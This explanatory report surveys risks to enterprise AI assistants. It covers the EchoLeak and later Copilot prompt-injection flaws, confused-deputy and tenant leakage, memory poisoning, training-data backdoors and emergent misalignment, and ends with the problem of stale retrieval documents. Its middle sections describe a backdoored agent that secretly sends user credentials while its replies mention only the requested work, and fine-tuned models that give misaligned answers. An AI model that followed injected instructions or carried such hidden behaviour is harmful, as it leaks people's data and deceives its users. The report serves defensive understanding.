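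Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting they could have used to prevent the attack before the fix.

The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces Microsoft's description of it as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information. Microsoft gave it a severity of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both used the same scoring system and agreed that the attack was easy, needed no privileges and seriously harmed confidentiality. Both therefore gave 3.9 points for ease of exploitation, but they differed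 on impact:

NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Unlike NVD, Microsoft counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the harm spread beyond the faulty component. When harm spreads this way, the scoring system raises the impact and applies the factor of 1.08. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether Copilot and the mailbox it searches are one system or two. Treating them as two seems more realistic, since the mailbox worked correctly and the data left through the assistant.

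Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from an AI system in commercial use, but Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The novelty was probably that the victim didn't have to click on anything. Although nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company, it meets the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability because an outsider could exploit it to harm confidentiality.

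### Official cases from 2026

Microsoft has since assigned identifiers to several similar flaws.

| Case | Product | How the instructions arrived | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | Text that someone submits through a form | CVE-2026-21520 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | A link that the user clicks | CVE-2026-42824 |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft Copilot | Malicious links, together with poisoned memory | CVE-2026-24301 |
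| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email that the user need not open | CVE-2026-124115, CVE-2026-124132 and CVE-2026-78501 |

The closest parallel to EchoLeak comes from the same research team, now part of the security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich announced in *ReLeak* (2026) three more ways to steal data from Copilot without a click. Faisal reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) that all three begin with an email that Copilot fetches when the victim asks an ordinary work question. The data then leaves through an image, a document that Copilot creates, or Copilot's tool for running code, which Microsoft had meant to cut off from the network. Microsoft rated the flaw in the code tool critical, with a score of 8.6.

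Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed the last of them on 15 November. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the cases support them. Blocking one way for data to leave did not stop Copilot from following instructions in an email, and new features such as running code created new ways for data to leave.

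ShareLeak shows that the instructions can arrive through forms as well as email. Some custom assistants built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio process forms that people fill in. The security firm Capsule Security found that these assistants treated text from the forms as trusted instructions, according to the security news outlet CSO. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) classifies the flaw as command injection, a category that long predates language models. Capsule also reported a second flaw, involving public forms for sales enquiries, which it considered critical but which reportedly didn't qualify for a CVE number. The absence of a CVE number is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

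SearchLeak is a less direct parallel because the instructions arrived in a link instead of a fetched document. The Next Web reports that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, which ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag. The flaw's severity was again disputed. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5, and this time NVD scored it higher, at 7.5.

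Atlassian, a project management software company, had a similar problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that the company fixed a flaw that let a single crafted link make its Rovo assistant leak company data.

### The confused deputy

In EchoLeak, Copilot stayed within the employee's permissions, which allowed it to read the files on the employee's behalf. But the request came from an outsider who had no right to read them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

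Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that reaches protected files through a second program with more rights, which here is the model. Ordinary access control doesn't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to open the file and it doesn't check whose text led the assistant to open it.

A stricter system could let the assistant use a file only if everyone whose text is in the prompt has permission to read it. Outsiders don't have permission to read the company's files, so an outside email could never appear in the same prompt as one. This rule would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also stop an employee from asking the assistant to check whether a supplier's email matches the contract. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes included options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, and acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

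The problem can also arise without an injected instruction. An indexing job with access to every file might copy the payroll file into the store. If the assistant doesn't check who is asking, an intern who asks about typical salaries may see a colleague's pay. The assistant would then have used the indexing job's permissions for someone who lacks them, even though nobody attacked the company.

### Leakage between tenants of a shared store

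The same fault can expose one company's documents to another. AI service providers often keep the data of several customers, called tenants, in one retrieval store because this is cheaper than running a store for each. OWASP warns that a search for one tenant may then return another's passages.

The similarity score does not depend on who owns a passage, so a leak between tenants is likely unless the provider prevents it. If two competing manufacturers both store their discount rules, the rules will have similar embeddings, and a question from one company will match both sets of rules closely. The provider has to add a filter that restricts each search to the right tenant, and a single search function without that filter is enough to cause a leak.

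Without the filter, a false document that one tenant plants in a shared store can also appear in another tenant's answers, even though the attacker never had write access to the victim's documents. OWASP also warns that attackers can reconstruct much of the original text from embeddings, so a leak of the embeddings alone can still expose what the documents say.

OWASP presents tenant leakage as a scenario and names no company where it happened. The mechanism is simple enough to make the risk credible, but the scenario gives no basis for estimating how common such leaks are. A leak would be a security failure even if a programming mistake caused it, because someone would have seen data they had no right to see.

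### Poisoned memory

Many assistants also keep a long-term memory of notes from earlier sessions, which they search much as a RAG system searches its store. One bad input can therefore affect later conversations. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, whereas a planted memory may resurface weeks later.

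When an assistant uses retrieval, an email with hidden instructions can affect new conversations too, because it stays in the mailbox and the assistant can fetch it again. Memory differs mainly in that the assistant has saved its own copy. Deleting the original email or web page doesn't remove that copy, and an administrator can't easily trace it if the assistant didn't record where it came from.

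TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a firm as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a useful fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the firm, so the hidden text has the lasting effect of a command even though it is mostly a false statement.

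The best-known experiment is MINJA, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker has no direct access to the agent's memory and only submits ordinary-looking queries, which the agent records. TechRadar reports that the false records entered the memory in more than 95% of cases and that the attack achieved its aim in more than 70%, across GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The attack can affect other people only if the agent shares memories across users, so keeping each user's memory separate would prevent this. Separate memories wouldn't protect against Forcepoint's web page, because the victim's own assistant reads it.

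These rates probably overstate the danger to current products, because the three models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026. TechRadar also cites a January 2026 paper on agents for health records, whose authors note that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions and that few studies have tested such attacks in realistic ones. But commercial products have been vulnerable too. In TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the security firm Varonis describes CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Copilot that included persistent memory poisoning and that Microsoft has fixed on its servers.

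Forcepoint proposes that assistants store each memory with its source, a risk score and a note of whether the user confirmed it. The risk score would be higher for a memory that gave instructions for future behaviour or concerned payments, and a memory that contradicted an existing one would need the user's approval. A genuine notice that payments above $2,000 now need a second approval would trigger all three checks. Asking the user is therefore safer than rejecting the memory, although a user who hasn't heard about the new limit may refuse the correct update.

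### Demonstrations and attacks in use

The attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT described above were tests by security researchers. In the GCVE entry for EchoLeak, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none", and Cato knows of no customers harmed through ReLeak. The GCVE page also includes a statistical forecast of exploitation, which is not evidence that anyone has used the flaw. In November 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the forecast still put the chance of exploitation at about 7%.

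However, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents. This does not establish that the tools have succeeded against a company.

The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because these attacks can be hard to notice. The EchoLeak attack kept its email out of the sources that the assistant cited. In ShadowLeak, the data was sent from the AI provider's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it in the browser or on its network. Microsoft can at least search the logs of a service it runs, but a company that has built its own assistant has to keep such logs and know what to look for.

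## Fine-tuning on bad examples, planted or accidental

A planted email or policy note can affect an assistant only while the assistant can still fetch it. A training example has a more lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, and deleting the example afterwards doesn't change them back. An attacker who gets examples into a company's fine-tuning data can also keep the damage hidden until a time they choose.

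### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is trained behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a rare phrase, a date or part of a file name, and the behaviour can be anything the model can do. Suppose the company with the payment rule fine-tunes a model to check invoices, using its past decisions as examples. Someone at the firm that prepares the data adds invoices with a particular reference code and labels each one "one approval is enough", whatever the amount. All the other examples are correct. The finished model asks for a second approval on a $6,000 invoice unless it carries the code.

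Training on this mixture reduces

*L*(θ) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; θ) − Σⱼ log *p*(*y*\* | *x*ⱼ with *t*; θ)

The first sum covers the clean examples and the second covers the poisoned ones, where *t* is the trigger and *y*\* is the answer the attacker wants. The model can make both sums small by learning the real rule and an exception for *t*. Because the clean examples never contain *t*, even a large number of them does little to undo the exception.

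Ordinary tests miss a backdoor for the same reason. If finance checks the model on 500 invoices and none contains the code, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could include it only by chance.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports the largest experiments up to that time on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Most of the experiments concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model processes general text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish there, and an attacker can also buy a lapsed web address that a dataset still points to.

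Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could supply. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, training 72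 models in total.

The attack was meant to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

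The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a company does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% for a dataset of 1,000 and 76% for one of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, but *n* also had a weak effect when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. In one version, the trigger made that model answer in German instead of English. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000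 or 100,000 examples. A company that treats a dataset with 0.1% bad examples as harmless would allow 100 of them in a dataset of 100,000, which was enough for the attack to work in these experiments.

A backdoored model can also outscore a clean one on a benchmark, which can mislead anyone choosing between them. One of the backdoored Llama models complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. It scored 75% on a set of easy science questions, while a model fine-tuned without poisoned data scored 50%, possibly because the poisoned dataset was more varied.

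The study's main figure has serious limits. The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining, but an attacker gains little from it beyond making the model useless when the trigger appears. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that earlier work found it harder to plant flawed code or bypass safety training. Anthropic also argues that attackers struggle more with getting their text into a dataset than with writing enough of it. For fine-tuning data, Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers might infiltrate the outside contractors who supply it, but they note that few people have studied how feasible this is.

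### Harmful behaviour takes more examples

Later researchers have tested backdoors in agents, which run commands as well as write text. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it for others to download. The model does ordinary software tasks correctly, but once the system date reaches a year the attacker chose, it also sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Its reply mentions only the work the user asked for. It did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the researchers found no trace of the backdoor in the model's scores on 18 benchmarks.

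Pallakonda and colleagues then varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. As in the earlier study, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

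Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor during pretraining, which makes an agent download and run a program the attacker chooses. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents using only clean data. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. That rose to 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. An attacker wouldn't have to insert that trigger, because the paths already exist on the company's computers.

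The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | 50 to 90 | Over 80% of triggered prompts |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Sending credentials to the attacker | About 1,000 | At least 90% of triggered requests in many runs |
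| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare trigger | Running the attacker's program | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, in at least one of 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, file-path trigger | Running the attacker's program | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts, in at least one of 32 attempts |

Poisoning with 250 documents may not work for every model or every attack. Hu and colleagues used only one dataset size, so their results don't show whether their attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. But they found that larger models were easier to backdoor, which is a bad sign for models far bigger than theirs.

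### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding good examples to dilute a few suspected bad ones can create a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on traits to a copy of itself through such data. A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

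Their explanation is a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the trait is *a* when the prompt contains the task (continuing a list of numbers), plus *b* when it contains the trigger (Michael's name). Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data fixes only the sum:

*a* + *b* = 1

With only this equation, training tends to link the trait to the task, and nothing unusual happens when someone asks Michael's questions about other subjects. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1, and the trait then appears wherever the name does.

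Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern with harmful behaviour. They used examples in which a model cheats to pass a test, with a system prompt that allows this. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. The models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. But company datasets often have that resemblance, as when thousands of correct invoices share a format with the bad ones. Someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

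### False medical facts

An attacker can also teach the model falsehoods without using a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

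*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A hospital that relied on those benchmarks would have missed this modest rise. The scores probably didn't change because general language tests rarely cover the specific claims the attacker changed. Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of its warnings were correct.

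Fine-tuning can do far more damage. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on patient notes paired with deliberately harmful advice. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients when fine-tuned on clean examples and for 20.4% when fine-tuned on poisoned ones. The rate at which it recommended dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. The model poisoned on drugs still scored 80.2% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8% for the model fine-tuned on clean examples.

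This attack needed a large share of poisoned data, and its effect grew as the share rose. It would also be easier to catch than a backdoor, since anyone who asked the model for vaccination advice on a few patients would notice it. The exam questions didn't reveal it because they tested general medical knowledge instead of the advice the model was meant to give.

### Damage nobody intended

Honest mistakes usually have no trigger, and clean examples on the same subject contradict them directly. Their effect therefore depends more on their share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying fractions ε of a model's pretraining text and measured the relative increase Δ in its perplexity on clean text. The result roughly followed a power law:

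Δ(ε) ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

*C* and *a* changed with model size and training length. Adding clean data should help with this kind of general decline, unlike with a backdoor.

The type of mistake matters too. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a classifier on 2,818 examples to sort texts into twelve topics, and it reached 86.9% accuracy with correct labels. Replacing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing the same number with the topic most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. These figures come from single runs, but the difference makes sense. Random errors are often absurd, like the example in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) that dates the Eiffel Tower to the 10th century, and they follow no consistent pattern. By contrast, a clerk who misfiles refund requests tends to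 put them all under billing, which teaches the model a wrong rule.

Models that write free text may tolerate less bad data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on data with only 10% incorrect examples dramatically reduced both its accuracy and its safety. The paper recommends avoiding unnecessary fine-tuning, which seems sensible for a company that mainly wants its assistant to know the payment limit.

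Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training examples contain no errors. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early warning that harmless, commonly used datasets can have this effect, though it was smaller than with malicious data. One plausible reason is that such datasets consist almost entirely of requests the assistant fulfils, so they train the model to comply and almost never to refuse.

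In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a different problem, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates of 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% over a broader set of 48. Most of the misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect with narrow incorrect data in many other domains, and linked it to internal features that represent a misaligned character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes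 emergent misalignment from weakened refusals, since the model does more than comply with bad requests, and describes the cause as still contested.

A company could cause this by accident, since a software firm might well fine-tune a model on its own old code, flaws included. Ordinary documents seem less risky. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written texts about villains, domination and harmful agency did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Assistants are usually fine-tuned on data in this question-and-answer format.

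Mixing in good data hides the problem more than it solves it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer in a format resembling the code examples. In another experiment, the bad examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, mixed with ordinary recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. A model can thus acquire something very like a backdoor even if nobody chose a trigger.

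### Whether an accident is a security matter

Most software vulnerabilities are programmers' mistakes, and they are not usually considered less serious for that. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability depends on whether someone can exploit a weakness and doesn't mention how the weakness arose. By that standard, a model that lost some of its safety behaviour through fine-tuning without malicious intent can have a vulnerability, provided that its refusals protected something, such as customers' personal data. A user who wants that data can exploit the weakened refusals whether an attacker or a careless developer caused them.

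If a classifier misfiles more refund requests after fine-tuning on bad examples, that is a reliability issue, because customers wait longer and the company loses money but no outsider gains access to anything. It could become a security issue if the classifier's job were to detect fraud and a fraudster learned which cases it gets wrong.

Conditional misalignment falls between these cases. Users trigger the behaviour only by chance until someone discovers the cue and can set it off on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues note that misaligned examples may get into training "accidentally or through poisoning", and it may not be possible to tell which from the finished model. The same is true of false medical claims, which people also post sincerely.

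Intent still affects both the likely damage and the investigation. An attacker picks a behaviour that is useful to them and a trigger they can control. An accident rarely produces either, so planted examples are more likely to lead to a serious loss. After an accident, the company only has to fix the data and the process that let the errors in. If somebody planted the examples, it also has to trace the culprit, as it would with a planted document. Examining the model can't show whether the examples were planted, so the evidence has to come from the provenance of the training data.

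### Repairing a trained model

A behaviour learned in training cannot be removed by deleting a passage, as a false policy note in a retrieval store can. The three main options are to go back to an earlier version of the model, retrain on cleaner data, or train the existing model further.

Going back to an earlier version is the most dependable of these, if the company kept one from before the bad examples arrived and knows when they arrived. Many companies fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights stored separately from the original model, and they can detach it. But this also removes everything useful the model learned from the good examples. Going back doesn't help if the backdoor was already in a model the company downloaded, as in the attack by Pallakonda and colleagues.

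Retraining without the bad examples keeps the useful part of the fine-tuning, but someone has to find those examples first. It would be risky to rely on removing only most of them. The backdoor experiments suggest that might be enough, but the number of examples a backdoor needs isn't fixed. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the number needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90.

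Further training on good examples is cheaper, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate below 30%. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a company usually wouldn't. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, general clean training didn't help much. The backdoor with the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and on 92.7% after two more stages.

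Emergent misalignment seems easier to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of benign data was enough to reverse it, even when unrelated to safety. Dubiński and colleagues found that this repair can be incomplete. After 10,000 good examples, their model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt resembled the insecure code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, but still much lower than the unrepaired model's.

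Researchers have also tried to correct models without retraining them, but in two studies the remaining failure rates would still be too high for a hospital or a bank. Yang and colleagues noticed that poisoned fine-tuning produced larger weights, so they shrank the largest ones. This lowered the success rate from 100% to 72% for an attack that made the model recommend unnecessary X-rays, and it worked less well on tasks that were more susceptible to the attack. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal signals as it generates text. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, and two versions of the method reduced this to 24.2% and 20.8%.

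Unless the company returns fully to a clean version, it also has to confirm that any of these repairs worked. An administrator can check a retrieval store by repeating the question and confirming in the log that the deleted passage no longer appears. But the company can only retest a model, and tests that missed the backdoor before the repair may also miss what remains of it.

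## Outdated documents in a retrieval store

An outdated policy can cost a company as much as a forged one, because staff following either will pay a $6,000 invoice with one signature. The right fix depends on why the old passage is still in the store.

### Three causes

Sometimes nobody has updated the source. Management may have announced the new limit in a meeting while the policy file in the connected folder still lists $10,000. The store then holds an accurate copy of an outdated document, and somebody has to edit the file because improving the indexing or the retriever won't help.

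In other cases finance corrected the file, but the index still holds the old text. The indexing job may not have run yet, or it may have added the new passages without deleting the old ones. Some systems also save finished answers and reuse them for similar questions, which creates another copy that can go out of date. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) treats a saved answer as stale if any web page used to produce it has since changed. Its method reuses an answer only if the questions are similar and the estimated chance that the answer is stale is below a set limit. Without the limit on staleness, an assistant could keep repeating "$10,000" after the company had corrected both the file and the index.

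The third cause is that the store holds both old and new versions of a document, each correctly indexed. Companies often keep old versions on purpose, since an auditor may need to know which limit applied last year. Re-indexing doesn't help, because the index already matches the folder. The mistake happens when the retriever ranks the passages or the model processes them.

### How often to re-index

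Index delays are the easiest of these causes to measure. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 1999) studies the same problem in search engines, which keep copies of web pages that change without notice. It defines freshness as the share of copies that match their originals at a given moment.

Their model assumes that each original changes at random moments, at an average rate λ. The chance that a copy is still correct *t* days after the last update is then e^(−λ*t*), which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Averaging this over the interval *T* between updates gives

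average freshness = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λ*t*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

Suppose a company's documents each change once every 100 days on average, so λ = 0.01, and the company re-indexes every 30 days. Then λ*T* = 0.3 and the average freshness is (1 − 0.741)/0.3, or about 0.86, so on average about 14% of the documents in the store are out of date. The share is close to zero just after each run and reaches 26% just before the next one.

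| Re-indexing interval | Out of date on average | Out of date just before the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 1% |
| 7 days | 3% | 7% |
| 30 days | 14% | 26% |
| 100 days | 37% | 63% |
| 365 days | 73% | 97% |

If a company re-indexes its documents as often as they change, more than a third of them will be stale, because some change just after a run and stay outdated in the index until the next one. To keep 80% fresh, the company has to re-index about twice as often as the documents change.

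If the company can't re-index everything that often, updating all documents equally often gives a higher average freshness than updating each in proportion to how often it changes, as Cho and Garcia-Molina proved. In their example, one item changes nine times a day and another once a day, and there is time for only one update. Updating the slower item is better because the faster one will soon be out of date again. The best schedule may even exclude items that change too quickly. This result counts every document equally, but a company should probably care more about keeping a payment limit current than a canteen menu.

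The researchers checked the model by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months. The gaps between page changes fitted the model well. Company policies may fit less well, since many change together at the start of a financial year. A company can avoid most of the delay by re-indexing each file as soon as someone saves it, but it can't do this for outside websites that don't announce their changes.

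The formula also counts a copy as fresh whenever it matches the source. If nobody updates the old payment policy, the store can be 100% fresh and still return the wrong limit.

### Why similarity ranking doesn't notice age

As in the earlier worked example, the retriever's score doesn't depend on a passage's date, so small differences in wording determine which version of a rule ranks first. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same problem for a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days".

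Naming the version in the question may not help. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked about the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library, but that version doesn't have the setting. The correct page ranked last of seven, behind pages for later versions that describe the setting in detail. The retriever ranks the passage with the most information about the subject highest, so a long, detailed old policy can also rank above a short notice that replaces it.

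A reranker could in principle do better, because it can take a date into account. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one current Wikipedia passage and 50 others that were outdated or unhelpful, and every passage carried its date. The score for a question was 1 if the reranker ranked the current passage first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

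The reranker with the best overall results had an average score of 0.66 on questions that explicitly asked for the latest fact, and 0.59 when only the present tense showed that the user wanted current information, as in most questions that employees ask. Another reranker, built on GPT-4o, put the current passage in the top five for 99% of the explicit questions, but its average score was only about 0.49, roughly what a reranker would get by always ranking that passage second.

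Across the 19 rerankers, 84% to 98% of the passages wrongly ranked above the current one were obsolete. That share depends partly on how many of the 50 alternatives were obsolete, so the scores are better evidence of the weakness. A system that gives the model five passages will often include the current rule but rank an old one above it.

### What outdated passages do to an answer

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *HoH*, to measure how outdated information harms retrieval-augmented generation. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found about 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed. Simple rules removed about three quarters of the pairs, such as those that differed only by a spelling correction. A small language model, trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled pairs, then removed most of the rest because the facts hadn't changed.

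For each remaining pair, a larger model wrote a question with two conflicting answers, one from the old sentence and one from the new. One question is who currently holds the post of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June snapshot and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July one. After automatic checks, the benchmark contained 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents. People who reviewed 500 of the questions found that at least 98% met each quality standard.

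The researchers tested models on 10,000 of these questions. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and instructions to use the most current information and reply "Unsure" if the model didn't know. Another model marked each reply as correct, unsure or harmful (wrong or misleading).

Ouyang and colleagues first ran a complete RAG system and grouped the results by whether it had retrieved current passages, outdated passages, both or neither. Outdated passages lowered accuracy even when the current one was present, and results were worse with only outdated passages than with neither kind. The team then controlled which passages each model received. The first three conditions in the table below also include two passages that are on the subject but don't answer the question. In the last condition, the model received no passages. Each cell gives the share of correct answers,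 then the share of harmful ones.

| Passages received | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 93.0% / 4.3% | 89.4% / 4.9% | 77.2% / 4.1% |
| Current and outdated | 80.8% / 14.6% | 68.5% / 19.4% | 53.7% / 19.9% |
| Outdated only | 14.0% / 81.0% | 12.4% / 77.3% | 8.3% / 69.0% |
| None | 9.4% / 28.6% | 4.1% / 15.1% | 0.7% / 2.1% |

Adding one outdated passage more than tripled the largest model's harmful answers. Passages that were merely unhelpful had a much smaller effect. Raising the number of unhelpful passages from two to six lowered the largest model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point when it also had a current passage.

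When given only an outdated passage, the models rarely output "Unsure". They gave slightly more correct answers than with no passages, so outdated passages are worse than none only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. A wrong answer is clearly worse when the question is about a payment limit, because an employee who reads "Unsure" can still ask finance.

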